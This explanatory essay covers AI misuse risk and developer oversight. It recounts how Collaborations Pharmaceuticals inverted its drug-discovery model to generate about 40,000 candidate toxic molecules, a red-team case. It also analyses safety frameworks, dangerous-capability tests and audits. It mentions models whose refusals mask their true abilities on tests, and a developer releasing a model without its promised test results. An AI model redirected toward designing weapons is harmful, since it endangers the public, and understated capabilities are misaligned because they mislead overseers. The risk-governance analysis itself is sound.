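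In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how drug-discovery AI could be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The conference, Spiez Convergence, belongs to a series that the Swiss government set up to identify scientific developments that could affect the treaties banning such weapons. Its host, Spiez Laboratory, is Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

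Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, reversed the aim of their software to see what would happen. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software rated some of the new ones as even more toxic. Both men felt uneasy and wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, so they stopped without making any of the molecules or narrowing down the list further.

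In March 2022 they described the experiment in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

### Why they had not thought of it

"The thought had never previously struck us," the company's scientists wrote in the commentary, the first page of which appears in Ekins's later slides on the case, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They were vaguely aware of concerns about work with pathogens and toxic chemicals, but they assumed these didn't apply to them because they worked on computers. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins "had not set our alarm bells ringing". The staff thought of both subjects as medicine, although few in drug research are closer to weapons.

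The firm's researchers had spent decades using computers to improve people's health, and saw their work as purely beneficial. They predicted toxicity in order to avoid it, so a better toxicity model looked like a safer product. But a model that is good at recognising harmful molecules is also useful to anyone who wants to find one, so each improvement made the software more open to misuse. None of the company's usual measures of success would have shown this.

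Their training had not prepared them to think about misuse either. The commentary says that drug researchers are not taught to consider it and that machine-learning researchers are not required to. It recommends that universities teach science students about misuse, especially those in computing.

Their field gave them no reason to doubt themselves. Urbina told Chemistry World that the team looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. He had never seen a chemistry paper that used machine learning to generate something toxic and also discussed the potential for misuse, whereas papers on new language models sometimes devoted more than a page to it. He also said that the latest data-sharing guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health did not mention misuse. The people in Yudkowsky's example of the smoke-filled room hide their alarm from one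 another, but chemists using machine learning apparently felt none, so anyone who wondered about misuse and checked the journals would have found no sign that others were worried.

The team wrote this account after the event and wanted other companies to recognise themselves in it, but it hardly flatters them. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, was harsher. He told Chemistry World that the result surprised him less than the field's shock at it. He said reversing the aim should be "a fairly natural 'red team' experiment" (one in which developers try to misuse their own product) for a company with this kind of data. The team had treated it as an afterthought, which he thought showed how far behind the field was.

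### The question, the test and the experts

Urbina said the request baffled the team at first, but they saw the answer within five minutes of discussing it. They already had the knowledge they needed. The wording of the request probably helped, because Spiez Laboratory took for granted that misuse was possible and asked how it might happen. If the laboratory had asked in 2020 whether the company's AI was dangerous, the company would have honestly said no.

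The test also took little effort. Urbina left existing software running overnight, so nobody had to approve a budget or a new project. If the experiment had needed months of work, the company might well have given a talk about theoretical risks and gone back to designing drugs. The run used so little compute that none of the compute thresholds in AI law would have applied.

The outside experts mattered most after the run, when they helped the company see the result as an arms-control problem and decide what it could safely publish. According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the commentary before submission. The authors had already removed some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. A company that made the same discovery alone would have had to make these judgments without any experience of weapons.

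All of this depended on an invitation to a conference that meets every two years and can hear from only a few companies. In its paper, the company described itself as one very small firm among many hundreds that used AI to design drugs, and said it did not know how many of the others had ever considered misuse.

### Predicting a molecule and making one

The main objection is that predicting a toxic molecule is far from making a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help people develop weapons.

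Von Csefalvay (2022) gave the fullest criticism in *A different shade of grey*. He agreed that people could misuse these tools, and said almost anyone who had designed drugs by computer already knew this. But he considered it very unlikely that an AI-designed chemical weapon would ever become a real threat, because the software cannot reliably tell whether a molecule can be made at a reasonable cost, and a weapon needs many properties besides toxicity. Existing weapons are also lethal enough that hardly anyone has a reason to invent new ones. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hampered honest researchers without stopping anyone else. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, also doubted that compounds with still greater toxicity would make much difference.

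The authors had already conceded some of this. They wrote in their commentary that causing serious harm would still take some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, and that they had not examined whether anyone could make the molecules. Urbina expected some of the predictions to be wrong. But they argued that AI still lowers the technical barrier, and that few checks stand between a design and a manufacturer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, similarly says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that any particular molecule was toxic.

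The critics are probably right that the 40,000 molecules mattered little. The experiment is weak evidence that AI has made chemical weapons easier to develop, but much better evidence about how companies notice risks. If von Csefalvay is right that nearly everyone in the field knew the tools could be misused, then knowing it was not enough to make a well-meaning company think about the consequences.

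### What became of the proposals

The company promised to restrict access to any models it offered to the public, and Urbina said he would discuss misuse in all his future papers. Urbina and his colleagues also proposed a code of conduct for companies, better training and a hotline for reporting people who were designing toxic molecules. In 2023 they published ten recommendations, including keeping a human involved, controlling access to models through online services and regulating the software.

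Governments took an interest, and Ekins lists a White House briefing in March 2022 and a talk that June to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He also spoke at a workshop held by the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and took a phone call from the FBI.

The proposals to control access had much less effect. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed biology and drug-design models released since September 2024 and found that only 3.8% were available solely through an online interface that lets the developer control their use. Anyone could obtain the code needed to run about 58% of the models surveyed.

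Some researchers have taken up the proposal to discuss misuse in their papers. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model trained on viruses, includes a risk assessment by the model's developers. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Nearly 200 protein-design scientists have also signed a public statement that acknowledges the risk of misuse and commits them to precautions.

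Ekins has become more ambivalent. In his slides, he calls for oversight of computational research and an assessment of risks and benefits before such work begins. He also asks whether his own experiment should have happened, and whether people might use restrictions on AI to attack science more broadly.

### Developers who met a number

A US government reporting rule gave the makers of the largest biology models a reason to think about weapons without being invited to. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of powerful models to report to the government. The general threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³, a thousandth as much. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* interpreted the lower threshold as a sign of how seriously the White House took biological risk.

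EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, announced a model called ESM3 in June 2024. It designs proteins, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). By the usual formula, that version would reach the threshold after this many tokens:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 9.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹

Protein models typically read one token for each amino acid. Fortune (2024) reported that ESM3 was trained on nearly 4 billion natural proteins. Even at 100 amino acids each, those proteins would supply about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens, so one pass through the data would have put the model well over the threshold. Unlike Urbina and Ekins, an engineer at EvolutionaryScale could have worked this out without imagining how anyone might do harm.

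The order required reports, but EvolutionaryScale also took precautions. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a framework for responsible development that the company published alongside the model. For a small version that anyone can download, EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords.

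The makers of Evo, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) reports their warning that a model like Evo could help researchers find new drug targets but could also help someone create harmful microorganisms. They asked scientists, security experts and policymakers to discuss how to prevent this. The developers of Evo's successor assessed its risks and tested it for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

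It is hard to say how much the number contributed to any of this. Both groups clearly understood the risk, and the order did not tell them to remove any data. Misuse was also a familiar subject among protein and genome designers by 2024, which it had not been among drug designers in 2020. Leaving out data does not make a model permanently safe either, because, as Epoch AI points out, others can train the model on the missing data once the developer has released the weights.

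The number also left a gap, which Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified. The lower threshold applied only if most of the training data was biological. A company could have trained a model on 40% biological sequences and 60% ordinary text with 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the biological threshold, without having to report it, because the general threshold was 10²⁶.

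Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse. A small model trained on the right data could therefore be more worrying than ESM3.

### What applies now

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), and no compute threshold for biology models has replaced the one it set. A model like ESM3 would usually also fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because it outputs proteins. The federal order of June 2026 leaves out biology, an omission that *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) called conspicuous.

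In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The policy applies if a scientist plans to create such a pathogen from a computer design, but it prohibits purely computational work only if an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved. A group of government agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

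In November the White House added a policy on synthetic DNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must now buy DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these duties apply to suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" to the developers of AI models.

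US policy now in effect follows the critics' reasoning. It leaves people largely free to design things on a computer and applies checks when they try to make them. This is sensible if making them is the hard part, but it gives a developer no reason to examine its own model. The checks on DNA would also have done nothing about Collaborations' molecules, because those aren't made from DNA.

Without binding rules, few developers report any precautions. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models and found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. Most of those were leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other models, 1.4% did, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment.

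Most biology models pose no substantial risk and need no safeguards, so these figures don't mean that the other models are dangerous. The survey also relied on published papers, so it provides little information about models that drug companies keep to themselves, as Collaborations might have done. About a fifth of the models were adaptations of earlier ones, and 58 were based on a single family, ESM-2. A precaution taken by the developer of a popular base model could therefore carry over to dozens of models built on it, until somebody trained the missing abilities back in.

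### A trigger before training

Researchers do not agree on what should replace the number. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design developers, told the US government that it expected no consensus on whether to monitor compute, restrict data, limit access or strengthen institutional oversight.

In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose a review before training starts if the developer can reasonably expect the model to have a worrying capability or plans to train it on sensitive pathogen data. They argue that this suits biology better than general-purpose AI because most biology models have a specific purpose that their developers know from the start, whereas a chatbot's dangerous abilities emerge without anyone intending them. For example, a team that sets out to predict how viruses evade the immune system can tell in advance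 that its model deserves a review.

Neither trigger would have worked for Collaborations. The company did not train its models on the kind of pathogen data Hanke and colleagues have in mind. It could have anticipated the worrying capability, but that trigger relies on the developer to think of it, and the company's staff had not. Hanke and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that funders also check for the triggers when they review grant applications. Funders could go further and ask every applicant how someone might misuse the proposed model. Avin already asks this of companies in a British start-up programme, in their first weeks.

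## What companies outside the largest labs promise to test and do test

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined its software because a Swiss laboratory asked it to. Twenty AI companies have promised to examine their models without being asked, and several of them are far from the frontier.

The British and South Korean governments announced the first sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies with weaker models or other main businesses, such as Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver and Samsung. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025.

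According to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework should set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and explain what the company will do if a model reaches one. The company also has to monitor how close its models are to these thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below a threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model.

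These promises apply only to frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Unlike Nvidia's own definition, this one covers a company that only matches the leaders. But a company has to know its model is at the frontier before its promise to test it applies, and it may need the tests to find out. The commitments therefore help an unsuspecting company only if its framework contains an earlier trigger for testing.

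METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve signatories that had published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It does not count IBM and Samsung, which published similar documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework.

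### Triggers that companies wrote for themselves

A good trigger goes off before a model becomes dangerous, takes few resources to check and makes a particular person act. The table gives a short verdict on each company's trigger.

| Company | What starts further testing | Early enough? | Cheap to check? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | A score above 50% on a coding test | Probably, for risks related to coding | Yes | The rule names nobody |
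| Naver, 2024 | Three months, or a sixfold gain | Yes, but only for models already classed as frontier | Yes | The rule names nobody |
| Naver, 2026 | A service's field, reach and likely impact | Not if a strong model runs a low-impact service | Yes | Service teams, a safety centre and the board |
| G42 | Matching a model that others have shown to be below the danger level | Probably | Yes, if those results are public | A governance board |
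| Cohere, Samsung | No level of ability | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| xAI, 2026 | A planned public release, or a year since the last full assessment | Yes for releases, less clearly for other changes | No | Designated risk owners |

Magic has the clearest rule, which applies when a model finishes a training run with a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the evaluations aren't ready, Magic must stop development until they are.

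The threshold was close to the best performance of its time, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scored 48.8% on problems from that spring. Developers had already tested and released models of that strength, so Magic would probably have had some warning before its own models became dangerous. A coding company runs coding tests anyway, and a computer can mark the answers. The rule suits Magic's concerns about cyberattacks and automated AI research better than its concern about biological weapons, because a model could know a lot of biology and still write mediocre code.

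A weakness of the rule is that Magic would start preparing the evaluations only after passing 50%. It would then have a finished model, a halted project and no tests, and its managers would be under pressure to accept whatever tests they could put together quickly. Preparing the tests at 40% would avoid this.

A similar rule would have suited Cursor, which also makes coding models. Cursor would probably have triggered it while still comparing base models, months before Composer 2 was ready.

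Naver, South Korea's largest search company, promised in its original framework (Naver, 2024) to test frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It proposed training compute as an indicator of performance, so checking the second condition takes almost no work.

The sixfold condition would rarely have mattered. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, a sixfold increase takes about 1.1 years (log 6 ÷ log 5), and Naver would have tested the system four times by then. The condition would help mainly when a company switched suddenly to a much larger model. It would also miss gains from better training, which have let Anthropic build frontier models with comparatively little compute.

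A bigger problem was that the schedule covered only the top tier of current systems. Naver listed the evaluation cycle for the tier below, "hyperscale" AI, as "Non-existent". It therefore could not learn from its regular tests that a hyperscale model had become a frontier model, because those tests applied only after someone had reclassified the model.

In July 2026 Naver replaced this framework with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which rates services instead of models. Staff consider whether a service operates in a field that Korean law treats as high-impact, how widely people will use it, and how much it could affect their safety, money or equal treatment. Edaily describes this as a move from a single standard based on performance to one that includes context. The new framework omits the three-month and sixfold rules and doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of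 control.

The new version of Naver's rules is better in two ways. Naver now reviews risks that arise when a service combines several models, including other companies' models, which Tesla and SpaceX have not addressed. It also makes service teams responsible for carrying out the rules, with guidance from an AI Safety Center set up in March 2026, and gives the board of directors the final decision. But a shopping assistant could get a low rating even if the model behind it were very capable. The center may well test the models too, but the rules don't require it to do so when a model reaches a particular level of ability.

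G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, uses other developers' test results to help decide which of its own models need in-depth study. It first runs public and in-house benchmarks related to a hazard. If its model scores lower than another developer's model that testing has shown to be definitely below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If the first tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in depth.

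Suppose another company has shown that its model, which scores 60% on a biology benchmark, can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. If G42's model scores 50%, G42 can stop testing, but if it scores 65%, G42 begins the in-depth study. This method takes few resources. Unlike Nvidia's definition, it also doesn't get looser as the frontier advances, because when the leading models cross a danger threshold, they stop being valid comparisons and G42 has to keep using an older, weaker model.

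The presumption can fail if two models with the same benchmark score have different strengths. If G42 trained a model on specialised laboratory data, that model might help an attacker more than another model with the same score. The method also depends on the other developer having tested carefully and published the results.

G42's plan for what happens next sets out four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security against theft. If G42 can't reach the required security level, it has to pause further development of the model's abilities. A governance board oversees the plan. According to Finance Middle East, the board's leaders include Chief Responsible AI Officer Andrew Jackson and Head of Technology Risk Alexander Trafton.

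Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has no comparable trigger. In its framework, Cohere (2025) rates each harm by its likelihood and severity at a typical customer. It considers discrimination in summaries of job applications highly likely, and malware unlikely because employers usually control what their staff can do with company software. Cohere acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

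This is a sensible way to decide what a bank's supplier should fix first, but it assumes that the customer's controls will work. Cohere can't check this when a customer runs the model privately, because it has no access to the customer's systems. Cohere also leaves out the risk of models acting or copying themselves without permission, because it considers research on that risk still immature. A company that waits for the research to mature before looking for these behaviors could easily be too late.

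Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on phones and other devices. It describes tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, followed by deliberate attacks on the model. It sets no threshold for severe harm. Samsung's *AI Ethics* presents the framework as fulfilling a different promise from the same summit, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which may explain the missing threshold. Models that fit on a phone are also unlikely to be near the frontier. But Samsung already compares each model with reference models, so it could add a rule like G42's with little extra work.

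### How xAI's framework lost its numbers

Although xAI is a large laboratory, its framework matters here because Tesla's computer-using agent depends on Grok. An early draft of the framework set limits on Grok's abilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, though it had promised to share its test results.

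The August version kept some numerical thresholds. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The biology and chemistry test measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so a model that knows how to make a weapon could still pass. That December, xAI (2025) still described its framework as containing quantitative thresholds.

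The current version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June and contains none. Evaluations remain a condition for public release, and xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. In between, it "may" run smaller evaluations after an update, a serious incident or a new integration that materially increases risk. Connecting Grok to Tesla's fast controller sounds like such an integration, but the clause covers only integrations into xAI's own systems and doesn't require testing. A year is also a long time between full assessments, given that Cursor went from its first agent model to Grok 4.5 in just over eight months.

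Naver and xAI both dropped numerical rules in the summer of 2026. Among the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A company may drop a number for innocent reasons. Benchmarks become too easy, and a limit that made sense in 2024 may mean little two years later. The company could replace the outdated number with a new one, but California's law may unintentionally discourage this. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a vague promise is harder to violate than a specific limit.

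### Scoring the twelve frameworks

In a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks. They took 65 criteria from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave a firm commitment a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

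| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

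The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For example, if there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 75% and 0% while another scored 10% and 50%, their averages would be 37.5% and 30%. A company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 62.5%.

Magic, Naver and Cohere came last. Together with G42, these smaller developers averaged 13%, compared with 22% for the other eight. G42 did much better than the other three and had the second-highest score for governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so its ranking should be read with some caution. G42 may have been told what a good framework contains, but that would still suggest that a company without a leading model can write a fairly good framework if it gets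 advice.

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Amazon and G42 suggested that attempts to attack a model might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. Such a process would matter most to a company that doesn't know what it has built. Testing for known hazards is still a good start, since a carmaker that only tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons would learn a great deal.

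Governance had the largest gap between the median score (20%) and the best available practice (75%). Smaller companies can improve their governance with little research or computing power. A company can name an executive responsible for severe risks, say who can stop a release and ask its internal auditors to check. Most of the twelve companies had not done so. The median score for a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit.

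Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure only promises, so a company could test carefully and write little about it, or write an excellent framework and ignore it. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough, and chose a standard they call aspirational. Magic's score of 11% shows how much the method can miss, because its framework, though thin in most respects, contains a trigger that an engineer could check in an afternoon.

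### What the developers do

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assesses what AI companies do as well as what they promise. For its July 2026 index, it collected public evidence on nine companies and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. The risk-assessment grade covers tests a company has carried out on its current flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations, trials with human volunteers and testing by outsiders.

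| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

None of the five companies below Meta scored above a D- for risk assessment. Even xAI, the best of them, had no data on whether its models could automate AI research and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

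An F from the Future of Life Institute can mean that a company did no serious testing or that it did not publish the results, because the institute relied mainly on public evidence, including company documents, news reports and outside assessments. It sent companies a survey to fill the gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it. Z.ai got an F even though it returned the survey.

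These grades also matter to companies outside the index. Airbnb runs an assistant on Alibaba's Qwen models, Kuaishou measured its reasoning recommender against a Qwen model, and Nvidia used a DeepSeek model to write training data. If an open model's developer got an F, those who download the model have little evidence that the developer checked it for dangerous abilities, though they might assume it did. They also can't rely on G42's shortcut of comparing a model with one that others have tested properly.

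The index doesn't grade Nvidia, Cursor, Tesla, Kuaishou, Meituan or Physical Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their models' positions on a public leaderboard and their continued investment in frontier models, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This is reasonable for an index of leading developers, but a company has to become well known for its models before anyone grades it. The 2020 survey of AGI projects had a similar limitation. Neither Nvidia nor Cursor published dangerous-capability results in the main documents for its 2026 models, and they lost no marks for this in any index.

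### A cheap first test

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies behind the frontier, with blanks for each company's own limits. A company can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as the model scores below chosen levels on general benchmarks and on benchmarks related to particular dangers, and the company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any of these three conditions stops being true, the company has to start full dangerous-capability testing.

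The last condition needs no test, because engineers know what data they used. It would arguably have applied to Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained on data from two databases of molecules. A similar rule would have applied to Collaborations' software from the start, before anyone at the company had thought about weapons, although METR had broader models in mind.

METR suggests benchmarks for each danger and gives some scores for comparison.

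| Danger | Benchmark | Human experts | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | ProtocolQA: questions about laboratory procedures | 79% | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | BioLP-Bench: finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | 38.4% | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul: finding security holes in real software | No figure given | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
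| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench: programming problems | No figure given | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

Anyone can obtain these tests, and running them takes almost no computing power. Recall the logistics company that trained a model with 40 billion active parameters using 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Answering a question takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model reads and writes 2,000 tokens for each, the whole test takes:

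2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁶) = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about one thirty-millionth of the training compute. A hundred such tests would cost the company far less than one failed training run.

These scores can understate a model's abilities, however. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may score badly on a biology test it could have passed. OpenAI's models lost marks this way when Cursor tested them. A company needs to test a version of its model that rarely refuses, with good tools and instructions, because an attacker with the weights could remove the refusals. METR took the o1 and o1-preview scores in the table from models that already had safeguards, so those models may have been more capable than their scores indicate.

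The template's example levels are also old. METR suggested setting them below the best models of early 2024. Today's strong open models almost certainly exceed them, so a company that downloads one would have to run the full set of tests before doing any training of its own. That is excessive for a business that only wants to summarise customer-service calls. A better rule for such companies might be to rely on the original developer's tests, if there are any, and to test again when their own training has added a lot to the model.

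METR's rule for later models could provide the second part. Under this rule, a company that has done the full tests repeats them every six months and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute includes improvements in training methods as well as ordinary compute. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2 took about four times as much ordinary compute as Kimi K2.5, so it would have needed new tests even if someone had tested Kimi thoroughly.

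Full testing raises a small company's costs because staff have to build realistic tasks, try hard to get the model to complete them, and read long records of what it did. Biology tests also require specialists, whom a software company is unlikely to employ.

Trials with people are particularly expensive. In a typical design, one group of non-experts attempts a harmless task that requires similar skills to making a weapon, and another group attempts it with the model's help. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance, is roughly:

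n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. If the model raises success from 20% to 40%, the company needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.04 = 84 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 300 in each group. A start-up with forty employees can't run a trial this large for every model, and it shouldn't have to. Most companies can rule out the need for a trial by running the cheap benchmarks, provided they choose the limits before seeing the scores.

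METR's template also requires a named person or team to run the tests and publish the scores, while several of the companies' own triggers leave open who does this. If the model reaches a limit, that person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company that the stricter rules now apply. They also have to forecast when this might happen, so that the company doesn't find out in the middle of a product launch. A fuller free template from METR (2025) includes reports on the risks of models that a company uses only internally.

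### What an outside auditor could add

An auditor could first check whether a company does what it says. Stelling and colleagues note that without such a check, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that publishes a lot. G42 has committed to annual external reviews, and METR's template includes a yearly audit and a discussion of the latest scores every three to six months.

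An auditor could do more good for a company that doesn't see itself as an AGI developer by raising the subject, as the Swiss laboratory did with Collaborations. An auditor who had worked with several AI developers would know to ask which base model a company used, how much compute it had added, and what the model could do outside the product.

An audit's findings depend on what the company hires the auditor to examine. Cohere pays outside specialists to try to break into its significant model releases before customers receive them. These tests are valuable for showing whether an attacker could compromise the model or the software around it, but they provide little evidence about what the model could help an attacker do to somebody else. Auditors also depend on the company for work and access, so the Future of Life Institute asks companies in its latest survey about their financial ties to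 the outsiders who test their models.

A company that has signed no safety commitments and has no safety framework is unlikely to order an audit of its models' dangerous abilities, but its customers or investors could require one. Business customers already send software suppliers long security questionnaires, and investors examine a company closely before buying a stake. Either could ask for METR's cheap benchmark scores and a note of who would act on them. The company would then have to run the tests even if it did not consider itself an AGI developer.

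## Earlier industries: the Port Authority, AIG, West Fertilizer and Facebook

Other industries have a longer record than AI of organisations facing risks outside what they saw as their work. The Port Authority, a transport agency, had to deal with homelessness; AIG, an insurer, endangered the financial system; West Fertilizer, a farm supplier, stored enough ammonium nitrate to wreck part of a town; and Facebook, a social network, helped people spread hatred before a mass expulsion. Researchers and official investigators later established in some detail who knew what and when.

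### Identity as a filter

Management researchers call people's shared sense of what is central to an organisation its identity. In 1991 Dutton and Dukerich published one of the best-known studies of organisational identity, about the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. The agency runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a large bus terminal in Manhattan, and at the time it also ran the World Trade Center. Dutton and Dukerich interviewed managers and other employees to trace how the agency dealt with homeless people in its buildings from 1982 to 1989. Oklahoma State University's *Real World Case Study* summarises their findings.

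Employees described the Port Authority as a technically expert, professional and ethical organisation that got things done, and said it was not a social services agency. In 1982 many of the city's cheap single-room hotels were closing, and hundreds of men lost their homes. More and more of them went to the agency's bus terminal, which had just been enlarged and renovated. The Port Authority treated this as a job for its large police force, which used the city's loitering law to remove people.

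By 1985 homeless people were also staying in the airports and the World Trade Center, and Port Authority managers had to set aside money for the problem. They still mainly wanted to move people out, though the bus terminal's managers had begun looking for social services agencies to take them. In 1987 the city repealed the loitering law, crack cocaine made more people homeless, and the police union, which was in a contract dispute, gave the press unflattering stories about the Port Authority. The public began to complain of inhumane evictions. The Port Authority set up a central team and paid for research. A year later it was funding two drop-in centres and arguing in public that homelessness was a problem for the whole region. When the city balked at running the centres, Port Authority staff increasingly accepted that they would have to deal with homelessness themselves.

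The Port Authority knew about the homeless people in its terminal, since anyone who walked through could see them, but it misjudged whose problem they were. It reconsidered only after the city took away its usual response and outsiders accused it of cruelty, which must have hurt employees who saw the agency as high-minded.

The old identity also made the change easier. Employees who were proud of fixing things began to feel rather heroic about taking on a job the city didn't want. A carmaker's engineers might similarly accept dangerous-capability tests as an extension of the safety work they are already proud of, but they would probably be less receptive if told they now worked at an AI laboratory.

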